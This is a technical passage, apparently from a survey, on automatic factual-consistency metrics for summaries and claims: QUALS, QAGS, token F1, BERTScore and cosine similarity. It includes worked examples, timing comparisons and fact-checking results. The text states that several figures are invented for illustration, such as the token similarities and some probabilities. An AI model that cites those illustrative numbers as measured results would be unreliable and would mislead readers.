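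These ratios are averages per token, so the probability of a whole pair changes far more. If the first pair has 14 tokens, its total log-likelihood falls by 14 × 2.615, or about 37, and its probability falls by a factor of roughly 10¹⁶. Amazon Science's *How to produce factually accurate automatic text summaries*, an article about the metric for general readers, attributes the low score to the answer's tokens. A flight number suits this method well because it breaks into several tokens that are all hard to guess without having seen the number.

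### The pair is conditioned on the text

The QUALS formula measures the likelihood of a question-answer pair given the evidence, but some descriptions reverse this. *Explainable Fact-Checking Through Question Answering* (Yang, Vega-Oliveros and colleagues, 2021), which tests QUALS on fact-checking claims, describes it as measuring "the likelihood of the evidence given the question-answer pair". Its introduction makes the same mistake, describing the likelihood of the summary and the document given the pairs. Amazon Science explains the direction correctly, and the survey of faithfulness research by Li and colleagues reproduces the formula correctly.

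Bayes' rule relates the two directions. For the probability of whole sequences,

log P(doc | q, a) = log P(q, a | doc) + log P(doc) − log P(q, a)

The same holds for the summary. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the term P(q, a), which leaves

log P(doc | q, a) − log P(summ | q, a) = [log P(q, a | doc) − log P(q, a | summ)] + [log P(doc) − log P(summ)]

The first bracket is the QUALS difference for one question-answer pair multiplied by the number of tokens in that pair. The second bracket compares the prior probabilities of the two texts, meaning how predictable each text is before anyone has seen the pair. This comparison is unrelated to whether one text supports the other.

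The second bracket would usually be much larger than the first. CNN/DailyMail articles average 781 tokens and their summaries 56. If every token had a log-probability of −3, the article's total would be −2,343 and the summary's −168, a difference of −2,175. The false flight number changed the first bracket by about −37. A metric that scored whole sequences in the reversed direction would therefore mostly measure how much longer the evidence is than the claim. It would still rank the pairs from one claim by their first brackets, because they all share the same second bracket, but it would badly distort comparisons between different claims.

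QAGen could not compute the reversed score, because it always takes the passage as input and assigns probabilities only to questions and answers. The reversed score would require a second model that generates passages from question-answer pairs. Yang and colleagues report no such model, so they probably ran the metric in its normal direction and only described it in reverse.

### Weaknesses that follow from the formula

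The following weaknesses are inferences from how the score is built, and Nan and colleagues did not measure them separately. Any number without a named source is invented.

**Question tokens dilute a wrong answer.** Take a pair with nine question tokens and a one-token answer. The question is equally likely given either text, but the probability of the answer falls from 0.9 given the claim to 0.005 given the evidence. The logarithm of 0.005 ÷ 0.9 is −5.19, and the score of the pair is

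(9 × 0 − 5.19) ÷ 10 = −0.52

With 19 question tokens, the score would be −0.26. As in other QA-based metrics, averaging over the questions weakens the signal further. With nine other pairs at 0, the claim as a whole gets −0.05, about the same as the correct AirAsia pair. Other questions often repeat the false detail, which would lower the score again, but how often depends on the questions QAGen generates.

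Shakeri and colleagues had avoided this problem when filtering pairs by scoring only the answer, because questions are usually longer and would have dominated the result. They also summed the logarithms instead of averaging them. This worked slightly better, and they suspected that averaging favoured long pairs of lower quality.

Nan and colleagues included the question so that the score would also reflect the question's factual consistency. For example, a model might generate "Who died at the age of 87?" with the answer "Phyllis Schlafly" from the summary that wrongly gives her age as 87. The answer is correct and the error is in the question, so a score for the answer alone could miss it. QUALS can detect the error because "87" has a low probability given the evidence. The drawback is that every harmless question token counts as much as the token that contains the error.

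A false name may lower the score mainly through its first token, because the model scores each token given the tokens before it, including false ones. If a claim names Angela Merkel and the evidence never mentions her, "Angela" should get a low probability. After "Angela", however, "Merkel" may be likely regardless of the evidence, because the two words often appear together in the model's training data. The second token then adds little to the drop in likelihood. This effect is weaker for unfamiliar names and codes such as "4U 9525".

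**A correct paraphrase also lowers the score.** If the evidence words the answer differently, and the probability of the claim's wording falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a pair with nine unchanged question tokens scores −0.22. This is better than the −0.52 for the wrong answer above, but close to the −0.26 for a wrong answer with 19 question tokens. A reader could not tell the paraphrase from that error by the scores alone.

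**A long document makes any one question less likely.** QAGen can ask about more things in an article than in a one-sentence claim. Suppose the claim contains five facts, the article used as evidence contains fifty, and QAGen is equally likely to ask about any fact in the text it is given. The probability of a question about a particular fact then falls from 1/5 to 1/50, even if the article states that fact clearly. The natural log of the probability falls by 2.30, which lowers the score of a 12-token pair by 0.19.

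The mathematics of a simpler version of the metric leads to the same conclusion. If QAGen drew its pairs at random from the claim, and the metric used total log-likelihoods instead of averages per token, the expected score would be

−KL(p(q, a | summ) ‖ p(q, a | doc))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so this simpler score could never be above 0. The score would be 0 only if both texts led to the same questions and answers with the same probabilities. A claim that reports one fact from a long article would score below 0 even if the article fully supported it.

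The actual metric can be positive because it searches for likely pairs and averages over tokens. Nan and colleagues report a mean of 0.02 for summaries that BART-large wrote for CNN/DailyMail articles, so the penalty for length must be small on that dataset, or something offsets it. QAGen's training may partly explain this, because NewsQA uses CNN articles and the model was therefore trained more on whole CNN articles than on short summaries of them. An article may also state a fact more than once, or give details that make a question easier to predict.

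The same QUALS score can mean different things on different datasets. For BART-large summaries on XSum, the mean score was −1.04, which means that a token was on average about 35% as probable given the article as given the summary. On CNN/DailyMail, the figure was 102%. Some of this gap reflects real errors. In the human annotations collected in the survey by Li and colleagues, 66.7% of BART's XSum summaries were unfaithful to the source, compared with 24.7% on CNN/DailyMail. XSum summaries also reword the article more heavily, which lowers the score. The mean combines both effects, so a score of −0.5 could be good for one dataset and poor for the other.

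Yang and colleagues chose a threshold of −1.2 for their fact-checking claims. An XSum summary with an average score would pass that threshold, although most of BART's XSum summaries contain errors. Nan and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because they used the metric to rank summaries for training. When one version of their method needed scores between 0 and 1, they rescaled the scores using the range found in the training examples.

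**QUALS doesn't show what answer the evidence gives.** If a QA-based metric that compares answers rejects the claim about Schlafly, a person can see that the evidence's answer was "92" and the claim's was "87". QUALS returns only a low number for the pair, and Yang and colleagues object that this makes its decisions harder to explain. The published code does save each token's score, so a user can find out that "87" caused the drop. But a contradicted detail and an unmentioned one both get a low probability, so the user still has to read the article to learn whether it mentions her age and, if so, what it is.

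Nan and colleagues also built a variant of QUALS that generates an answer. They give QAGen the evidence, force it to reproduce the question from the claim, and then have it generate its own answer. They compare this answer with the original using token F1. The variant still uses a single model, but comparing answers brings back the problem of correct answers that share no words with the original.

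### Cost compared with QAGS

Nan and colleagues estimated how long each metric would take to score summaries for the 11,490 articles in the CNN/DailyMail test set. On one NVIDIA V100 GPU, QAGS would take about 93.6 hours and QUALS about 1.7 hours, which is the basis for their claim that QUALS is 55 times faster.

Only QUALS was fast enough to use in training. Scoring six summaries for each of 287,112 training articles with QAGS would have taken 14,033 hours, or 584 days, on one GPU. With QUALS, it took 66 hours on a machine with four GPUs.

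QUALS needs less computation than QAGS largely because it replaces the answering model with likelihood scoring. Nan and colleagues' version of QAGS generated 30 questions per summary and answered each one twice, once from the summary and once from the article. QUALS generates question-answer pairs from the short summary only, then scores those pairs against the article. A model can score all the tokens of an existing sequence in one pass, whereas generating a new sequence takes a separate step for each token.

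However, Nan and colleagues timed a slower version of QAGS than the original by Wang and colleagues. They used 30 questions instead of 20, and an answering model based on ALBERT-xxlarge instead of BERT-large. ALBERT-xxlarge is more accurate but takes longer to run.

A later comparison found a much smaller gap. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Just ClozE!*, timed several metrics without speeding any of them up through parallel processes or lower numerical precision. They could not get the official QAGS code to work properly and used another implementation. Dividing Nan and colleagues' totals by the number of summaries makes the two sets of results comparable:

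| Metric | Seconds per summary, Nan and colleagues | Seconds per summary, *Just ClozE!* |
|---|---|---|
| QUALS | 0.53 | 1.01 |
| QAGS | 29.3 | 2.20 |
| QAFactEval | – | 1.96 |
| FEQA | – | 3.00 |
| QuestEval | – | 4.37 |
| SummaC (entailment model) | – | 0.19 |

Running times for QUALS differ by a factor of about two between the two comparisons, while those for QAGS differ by a factor of 13, so most of the disagreement about the speedup comes from how each team ran QAGS. QUALS was still the fastest of these QA-based metrics in the second comparison, taking about half as long as QAGS or QAFactEval. SummaC, which generates no questions, took less than a fifth as long as QUALS.

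## What token F1, BERTScore and cosine similarity measure

Token F1, BERTScore and cosine similarity compare two texts without generating any questions. Token F1 counts the words the texts share, BERTScore matches their tokens by contextual embedding, and cosine similarity compares embeddings of the whole texts. All three are fast, but they can give a false claim a high score because a claim can contradict its evidence while repeating nearly all of its words.

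### What the scores compare

Researchers apply these scores to three different pairs of texts, and results for one pair may not hold for another.

Comparing a claim with its evidence is the only one of these uses that tests factual consistency directly.

Comparing a claim with a human-written reference, such as a summary or translation, tests whether the two have the same content. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore for this purpose and tested it on translations and image captions. A claim that the evidence fully supports can score low if the reference reports other facts from the same article. A claim can also score high by repeating an unsupported detail from the reference. This is a risk on XSum, where most of the journalists' reference summaries contain unsupported content.

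Comparing one answer with another is the last step of most QA-based metrics, where the texts are usually only a few words long.

### Token F1 and the bank example

Token F1 ignores word order. If M is the number of words that the two texts share, counting repeated words as often as they occur in both, then

precision = M ÷ words in the claim

recall = M ÷ words in the evidence

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2M ÷ (words in the claim + words in the evidence)

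The same formula appears in research on summarization as the F1 version of ROUGE-1.

Suppose the evidence is "The bank sued the regulator in May." Leaving out "the", five claims score as follows:

| Claim | Supported? | Shared words | Precision | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator sued the bank in May | No | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The bank never sued the regulator in May | No | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
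| The bank sued the regulator in June | No | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The bank sued the regulator | Yes | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The lender took the watchdog to court in May | Yes | 2 of 7 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Every false claim scores higher than both true ones, so the AUC for these five claims is 0. The example is constructed to produce this result, but each edit is ordinary.

"The bank sued the regulator" loses points only because it leaves out the month. Token F1 is symmetric, so it would also give 0.75 if the short sentence were the evidence and the long one the claim, even though the evidence would not support "in May". Precision is 1.00 when the claim omits the month and 0.60 when the claim adds it, so it distinguishes the two cases.

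Precision is also the better choice when the evidence is long. An average CNN/DailyMail article has 781 tokens and an average summary has 56. At those lengths, a summary copied word for word from its article has a precision of 1 but a token F1 of 2 × 56 ÷ (781 + 56), or 0.13. However, a long article contains many different words, so a wrong name or month in the claim is more likely to appear somewhere in it and count as a match.

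Counting pairs of neighbouring words partly accounts for word order. The claim with the swapped roles shares only one of its four pairs with the evidence ("in May"), so its score falls from 1.00 to 0.25. The claim with the wrong month gets 0.75, and the true paraphrase falls to 0.20, so both false claims still score higher than the true one.

### BERTScore

BERTScore replaces exact word matches with degrees of similarity. A language model computes a contextual embedding for every token in both texts. Each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text:

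precision = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(cᵢ, eⱼ)

recall = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(cᵢ, eⱼ)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the embeddings of the claim's tokens, e₁ to eₘ are the embeddings of the evidence's tokens, and cos is cosine similarity, defined below. The final score is usually the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence.

The matching is called greedy because each token takes its best partner regardless of what the other tokens have chosen. With invented similarities, and again without "the", the true paraphrase might be matched like this:

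| Claim token | Closest evidence token | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| lender | bank | 0.90 |
| took | sued | 0.82 |
| watchdog | regulator | 0.88 |
| to | in | 0.80 |
| court | sued | 0.85 |
| in | in | 0.95 |
| May | May | 0.97 |

"Took" and "court" are both most similar to "sued". Precision is the average of the last column, 0.88. Recall, calculated from the five evidence tokens, is 0.91, so the final score is 0.90. Token F1 gave this claim 0.33, so using embeddings recovers most of the score that token F1 lost.

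The four copied words in the claim with the wrong month might match at 0.97 or 0.98. "June" might match "May" at 0.90 because the two words occur in similar contexts. The average is then 0.96, so the false claim still outscores the true paraphrase.

### Why BERTScore values are close together

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScore values for English mostly fall in a narrow band near the top of that range. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the geometry of contextual embeddings causes this. Greedy matching should also contribute, since the score averages only each token's best match.

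They estimated the bottom of the band by scoring a million pairs of random, unrelated sentences. The average, b, becomes the new zero:

rescaled score = (score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

One German-to-English translation system had a raw score of 0.943 and a rescaled score of 0.664. These figures imply a b of about 0.83, so two unrelated sentences would typically score about 0.83 with that embedding model. With the same b, the invented scores of 0.96 and 0.90 become 0.76 and 0.41.

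Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but does not improve the metric. The formula stretches all scores by the same factor without changing their order, so the AUC stays the same.

### Cosine similarity

For whole texts, an embedding model turns each text into a single vector. With u for the claim's vector and v for the evidence's,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

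This score is symmetric, like token F1, but it doesn't show which word caused a low value, because the model has merged all the words into one vector. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists three kinds of edit that change a sentence's meaning but keep nearly all its wording: attaching a modifier to a different noun, swapping who did what to whom, and adding or moving a negation.

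### Synonyms, numbers, negation and swapped roles

Embeddings handle synonyms well. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars". Token F1 is 0.25 for "consumers prefer imported cars" and 0.44 for "people like visiting places abroad", which has a different meaning. BERTScore can match "imported" with "foreign". Zhang and colleagues also ranked 560 German-to-English translations by similarity to a human reference. The pair "Hewlett-Packard to cut up to 30,000 jobs" and "Hewlett-Packard will reduce jobs up to 30.000" ranked 39th by BERTScore and 441st by BLEU, a standard score based on shared word sequences.

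The same ranking also shows the opposite problem, with some mistranslations placed much higher by BERTScore than by human raters. One translation changed "German" to "English" in a sentence about language skills. It ranked 558th of 560 by human rating but 131st by BERTScore. Another had "Tuesday" instead of "Monday" and ranked 413th by human rating but 135th by BERTScore.

In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) changed only the numbers in financial sentences. Sentences reporting a 2% and a 20% revenue increase had a BERTScore of 0.97. The score was higher for "4%" and "40%" (0.976) than for "3.56%" and "4%" (0.964). They attribute this partly to how the model splits numbers, since "3.56" becomes three tokens, none of which represents the whole value.

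They then tested whether BERTScore scores a small change to a number higher than a large one. Among variants of one sentence, it ranked the closest number above the farthest in 92% of cases with random changes and 83% with rule-based changes, such as shifting a date. When the two pairs came from different sentences, accuracy fell to 67% and 48%, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. These tests do not measure whether a wrong number scores below a correct paraphrase, which matters more for factual consistency than the size of the error.

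The problem extends beyond BERTScore. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 text embedding models on synthetic financial data and found that they generally captured numerical details poorly. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for harmful edits that BERTScore does not penalise, and many of those it found changed numbers, dates or pronouns.

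**Negation.** *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares versions of a long sentence about extra funding for a grant programme. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96. After one of the sentences was negated, the similarity was 0.98.

BERTScore may detect negation and antonyms better than other similarity scores. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports that BERTScore was the most sensitive of the original metrics to both in DEMETR, a test that adds controlled errors to translations. The paper also found that training an embedding model on negated sentences made the model more sensitive to both.

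Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore and BLEU on pairs in which words trade places, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore separated true paraphrases from false ones with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 for BLEU, so contextual embeddings carry some information about word order. On ordinary pairs of questions, BERTScore's AUC was 0.76 and BLEU's was 0.71.

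*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of edit across 29 embedding models. A program converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one part of the graph, and converts the graph back into a sentence. An entailment model then keeps only the sentences that clearly contradict the original. In a sample of 200 pairs, two people almost always agreed that the meaning had changed. The table gives the share of cases in which the altered sentence was at least as similar to the original as a true paraphrase was.

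| Edit | Altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 31% |
| Negation | 29% |
| Swapped roles | 21% |
| Detail removed | 10% |
| Word replaced by a more general one | 9% |

On the more heavily reworded of the two datasets, the best model scored 0.80 overall and the worst scored 0.34.

### How much of the problem is wording

In most of these tests, the false sentence keeps the original wording and the true paraphrase changes it, so a model could fail because it does not represent negation at all or because shared wording outweighs the negation. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated these explanations with 80 pairs of short instructions. Some variants of each original instruction kept its meaning and others reversed it, and both groups included wordings close to the original and wordings far from it.

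When Frias compared closely worded reversals with distantly worded paraphrases, the reversals nearly always received the higher similarity score. The AUC was at most 0.04 for all nine embedding configurations on both tasks. With shared wording held constant, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. When reversals and paraphrases with equally close wording were compared directly, the two best configurations reached 0.79 to 0.90. Some embeddings therefore represent the reversal, but differences in wording affect the score more.

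This is still a serious problem in practice, since people usually negate a sentence by changing a word or two and paraphrase it by changing many. Frias also audited a working system that used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The system accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96 against a threshold of 0.60. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, since even one chosen using the test data gave a balanced accuracy of no more than 0.58.

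The study used only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording, labels from one annotator, and one audited system, so the ranges for individual models are uncertain.

### Shared topic and shared information

Deutsch and Roth (2021), in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, compared machine-written summaries with human references to examine which word matches make up a score. In one of their examples, the reference is "Federer beat Nadal yesterday". "Nadal lost to Federer" has similar information, while "Federer and Nadal's match was close" is only on the same topic, but both share just the two names with the reference.

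ROUGE-1 and BERTScore can both be written as lists of weighted token matches. ROUGE-1 gives every exact match a weight of 1, while BERTScore weights each match by the cosine similarity of the tokens' embeddings. This let Deutsch and Roth calculate what share of the total weight came from a given kind of match.

Their first analysis used summaries in which experts had marked every phrase that expressed a particular piece of information. A match between two tokens counted as shared information if both belonged to phrases with the same mark. On average, such matches made up 25% of the ROUGE score and 15% of BERTScore.

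The second analysis sorted matches by grammar. Matches between nouns, names, verbs and other content words counted as shared topic. Matches counted as shared information only when a verb matched along with its subject, its object or both.

| Share of the score from | ROUGE-1, TAC 2008 | BERTScore, TAC 2008 | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic words | 70.6% | 57.9% | 75.0% | 59.2% |
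| Function words such as "the" | 54.6% | 32.4% | 48.4% | 28.7% |
| Verbs with their subject or object | 2.2% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 3.2% |

TAC 2008 is a collection of summaries that each cover several news articles. The columns do not add up to 100% because one match can belong to more than one group.

Deutsch and Roth conclude that both scores mostly reflect whether two summaries discuss the same topic. The last row makes the evidence for this look slightly stronger than it is, because the definition is so strict that identical texts would not reach 100%. In an exact copy of the bank sentence, only "bank", "sued" and "regulator" would qualify, or 43% of the seven words. But 43% is far above 2.2%, and the experts' markings, which do not depend on grammar, support the same conclusion.

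The analysis covers comparisons with a reference, but its conclusion matters even more for comparisons with the evidence. A summary nearly always has the same topic as its source, whether or not it is correct, so a score that mainly measures topic does little to distinguish correct summaries from incorrect ones.

### Detecting unsupported answers from retrieval systems

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. One low-compute way to look for unsupported answers is to compare the embeddings of the answer and the documents. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested this with a score equal to 1 minus the cosine similarity between the answer and the closest document, so a high value suggested an unsupported answer. The main detector averaged this score with an entailment score and a token-level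 similarity score.

Sinha set the threshold so that the detector flagged about 95% of known unsupported answers, then counted how many supported answers it wrongly flagged.

| Test set | Source of the unsupported text | Supported texts flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha exchanged answers between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Answers, summaries and other texts by several models | 88% |
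| HaluEval | False answers written by ChatGPT | 100% |

A detector that flagged texts at random would also flag about 95% of the supported ones at this setting. The HaluEval result is therefore no better than chance, and the RAGTruth result is close to chance. The WikiBio figure is very uncertain because only about 8% of its 238 texts were free of errors. On Natural Questions, the false answers were answers to other questions, so the detector could catch them by topic alone.

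HaluEval is the only dataset for which Sinha reports results for cosine similarity alone, and there it also flagged 100% of the supported answers. Replacing the embedding model with OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large gave the same result. When asked directly whether each answer was faithful to its document, GPT-4o-mini flagged 7% of the supported answers and caught 67% of the unsupported ones. At a threshold that also caught 67%, the embedding-based detector would have flagged about 78% of the supported answers. This gap is more striking because GPT-4o-mini is now an old and weak model.

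Not all of this failure is specific to embeddings, since the entailment score alone also flagged every supported answer on HaluEval. A combination of two entailment models flagged 57% of them.

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, reports an AUC of 0.94 for cosine similarity on HaluEval. This seems to contradict Sinha's result, but Marín compared the answer with the question, while Sinha compared it with the document. The high AUC may also come from how the dataset was made. ChatGPT was instructed to write the false answers, and Marín argues that this leaves traces in the text that are unrelated to the error.

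To test this, Marín had a person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory and paired each false answer with a correct one of similar length. The correct answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the embedding model, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. On TruthfulQA, whose false answers are common misconceptions, the AUC was 0.37, so false answers were usually closer to the question than true ones. Marín attributes this to false answers such as "Sydney" fitting a question about Australia's capital as well as "Canberra" does. These tests concern truth more than consistency, because the similarity scores were computed without a source document.

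In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) scored 5,000 answers that Llama 2 gave to questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUC was 0.41 for cosine similarity and 0.42 for token F1. Reversing the scores would raise these figures only to 0.59 and 0.58. This is weaker evidence than Sinha's because another language model supplied the labels, and because the scores seem to compare each answer with the dataset's correct answers instead of the passage. Some of the questions have no correct answer, so a correct refusal had nothing to match.

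### Where these scores work well

The clearest advantage of these metrics over QUALS is speed. Token F1 needs no model. Zhang and colleagues scored about 192 sentence pairs per second with BERTScore on a single consumer graphics card from 2017. QUALS scored only one or two summaries per second, although those texts were longer.

Token F1 is also transparent, because anyone can recompute it by hand and list the unmatched words. For "The bank sued the regulator in June", the only unmatched word is "June", which is the error. The list picks out the error here because the rest of the claim copies the evidence. In the paraphrase about the lender and the watchdog, five of the seven words are unmatched, but none is wrong.

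Token F1 is therefore most useful for text that stays close to its source. This fits its results in *TRUE*, which were better than chance on CNN/DailyMail but close to chance on XSum, where summaries are more heavily reworded. Copying also helps when token F1 compares answers within a QA-based metric. *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that token F1 classified 91% of FEQA's answer pairs correctly, and attributed this to the summaries' reuse of the article's words.

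Embedding similarity is good at detecting off-topic text, such as the exchanged answers in Sinha's test. It can quickly filter out answers unrelated to the retrieved documents before a slower method checks the rest. Neither token overlap nor embedding similarity is reliable for a claim that rearranges the evidence's words, such as "The regulator sued the bank in May".

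## Experiments that keep the questions fixed and change how answers are compared

A QA-based metric combines a set of questions with a way of judging the answers, so a gap between two complete metrics doesn't show which part caused it. Keeping the questions fixed and changing only how the answers are compared separates the two. Yang and colleagues tested QUALS, BERTScore, cosine similarity and token F1 this way on fact-checking claims about Wikipedia pages. QUALS did worst, with an accuracy of 56.0% where guessing would give 50%. Token F1 did best of the four at 63.8%, well below the 73.4% of a model they trained to compare the answers.

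### The Fool Me Twice comparison

In *Fool Me Twice*, Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) collected the claims through a game. A player gets a random Wikipedia page, writes a true or false statement about it, and marks one or two passages that show whether the statement is true. Other players then see two statements and try to pick the false one before time runs out. They lose points for each piece of evidence they ask for, and the writers get those points if the players still choose correctly. The writing screen highlights words that would help a search program find the evidence, which encourages writers to avoid them.

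Many of the 12,968 claims are therefore hard to match to their evidence by wording. One supported claim is that the French composer Darius Milhaud had a child who was his second cousin. The evidence states only that Milhaud married his cousin and that she gave birth to a son.

Yang and colleagues used the passages that the authors had marked, so a failed search could not affect the results. A language model wrote 64 question-answer pairs for each claim. Removing pairs whose answer did not appear in the claim left an average of 11.5 per claim. A separate model then answered the same questions from the evidence. Token F1, BERTScore and cosine similarity each compared the two answers to every question, and each metric's average over the questions was its score for the claim. QUALS used the same pairs but not the answers from the evidence, because it is calculated only from the likelihood of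 the claim's pairs. Replacing another metric with QUALS therefore removes the answering model as well as the comparison of answers.

The thresholds come from the development set. The last five rows show models that Yang and colleagues trained on labelled claims, with accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Method | Threshold | Development accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUALS | −1.2 | 56.1% | 56.0% |
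| BERTScore | 0.843 | 58.7% | 62.3% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.305 | 61.2% | 62.8% |
| Token F1 | 0.06 | 64.1% | 63.8% |
| Trained on the claim alone | – | 59.2% | 61.6% |
| Trained on the questions alone | – | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| Trained on the answer pairs alone | – | 74.2% | 72.6% |
| Trained on answer pairs, questions and claim | – | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| Trained on the whole claim and evidence | – | 76.2% | 74.6% |

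The test set has 1,380 claims, and 49.4% of them are supported. For an accuracy p measured on n claims, the standard error is

√[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

At 62%, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 1,380), or 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval for each similarity score is about ±2.6 points. The uncertainty is probably a little larger, because the claims come from only 234 Wikipedia pages and a method may make related errors on claims from the same page.

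Token F1 classified about 20 more test claims correctly than BERTScore and 14 more than cosine similarity. Leads this small could easily be chance, although the three scores ranked in the same order on the development set. QUALS's gap is less likely to be chance, because it was 6.3 points behind BERTScore, which is more than three standard errors even if the two methods' errors are unrelated.

BERTScore's two results also suggest how noisy the accuracies are. Its accuracy was 3.6 points lower on the development set than on the test set, even though Yang and colleagues chose its threshold to suit the development set. They searched for each threshold by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range and is reliable only if accuracy rises to a single peak. Accuracy can rise and fall several times as a threshold moves, so some of the four scores may have a better threshold than the one in the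 table.

### Models without the evidence

A classifier trained on the claim alone reached 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points across runs. It had no evidence to check the claim against, so it must have learned regularities in how people write false statements. BERTScore, cosine similarity and token F1 were computed with evidence that settles every claim, but they scored at most 2.2 points higher. QUALS scored 5.6 points lower than the claim-only classifier and about the same as the classifier trained on the questions alone.

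The classifier had an advantage, since it learned from 10,419 labelled claims while the four scores had only a threshold to fit. The scores may still use the evidence, but the classifier's result shows that an accuracy in the low sixties on this dataset is a weak sign of fact-checking. Eisenschlos and colleagues reached 79.1% without evidence on FEVER, an older dataset of Wikipedia claims, compared with 61.9% on the Fool Me Twice development set.

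This control is more important with newer models because they can also draw on facts learned in training, so a metric built on one could score well on public claims without testing consistency. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same instructions with and without evidence. On 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, accuracy was 81.0% without evidence and 87.3% with the correct evidence, a difference of four claims. With passages from a simple keyword search, accuracy fell to 38.1%. On 55 climate claims, the correct evidence improved the result by one claim.

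The more informative comparison in Yang and colleagues' table is between token F1 and the model trained on the answer pairs alone. Both used the same answers, yet the trained model scored 8.8 points higher and came within two points of the classifier that read the full claim and evidence. Most of the useful information was in the answers, but the simple scores did not capture it. Some of the trained model's lead may come from learning what false answers tend to look like, since the claim alone gives 61.6%. A model trained only on the claim's answers would have measured this, but Yang and colleagues did not include one.

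### Why QUALS may have come last

Yang and colleagues don't analyse QUALS's errors, so any explanation has to be inferred from the method and the data. One likely cause is that the claim writers had an incentive to avoid the evidence's wording. A question-answer pair containing "second cousin" should be improbable given a passage that only mentions a marriage between cousins, although the claim is true. The QUALS formula also implies that many harmless question tokens can dilute the effect of a single wrong answer.

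The evidence may have caused further errors. It averages 31 words in the test set and often refers to its subject as "he". For example, one claim is about a baseball player called Gordon, but the evidence for it never gives his name. Any question-answer pair that names Gordon becomes less likely given that evidence, whether or not the claim is true. Nan and colleagues designed the metric for full articles, which usually name their subjects.

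It is also unclear which datasets Yang and colleagues used to fine-tune the question generator. Their paper describes it as a BART-large model fine-tuned on XSum and CNN/DailyMail, which, as summarization datasets, contain no question-answer pairs. Their conference slides instead list SQuAD and NewsQA, which Nan and colleagues also used. The slides are more plausible, and if they are right, the generator is close to the original. The paper and the slides also name different answering models but report identical results, so at least one of those descriptions must be wrong.

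Other details of the procedure differed from the original. Yang and colleagues generated the pairs with beam search and do not mention the diverse beam search used in the original algorithm. Their published examples also contain several pairs with the same answer, which the original filter would have reduced to one. The 56.0% therefore applies to this version of QUALS, on a kind of text it was not designed for.

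### What a token F1 threshold of 0.06 means

An average token F1 of 0.06 is a very low threshold, and in practice it comes close to accepting any claim with at least one matching answer. With ten questions, one exact match gives an average of 0.10, so the metric accepts the claim even if the other nine answers share no words with the evidence's answers. If the only match is partial, with an F1 of 0.5, the average is 0.05 and the metric rejects the claim.

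Many supported claims must also have had few matching answers for the best threshold to be this low. If most had averaged 0.5, a higher threshold would have separated them better from the rest. Some answers fail to match because of rewording, others because the answering model is wrong or gives a correct answer that covers a different phrase.

BERTScore's threshold of 0.843 is similarly low. Random pairs of sentences score about 0.83 in the example Zhang and colleagues used to explain rescaling. If the same baseline applies to short answers, 0.843 rescales to (0.843 − 0.83) ÷ (1 − 0.83), or about 0.08. All three similarity scores depend on the questions here, because a claim can pass as soon as one or two questions happen to produce matching phrases.

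### The MacPhail example

Yang and colleagues illustrate their method with a claim that the baseball executive Lee MacPhail "passed away at his home at the age of 92". According to the evidence, MacPhail died at his home in Delray Beach, Florida, on November 8, 2012, aged 95. The claim is false because it gives the wrong age. The table groups the ten questions and adds up the weights that the trained comparison model gave them.

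| Questions | Claim's answer | Evidence's answer | Relation between the answers | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five about his age at death | 92 | 95 | Contradictory | 83.8% |
| "Where did MacPhail die?" (twice) | (at) his home | Delray Beach, Florida | Both true | 8.6% |
| "When did MacPhail die?" | at the age of 92 | November 8, 2012 | Not comparable | 3.2% |
| "Who died at the age of 92?" and a variant | MacPhail | No answer | The question contains the error | 4.4% |

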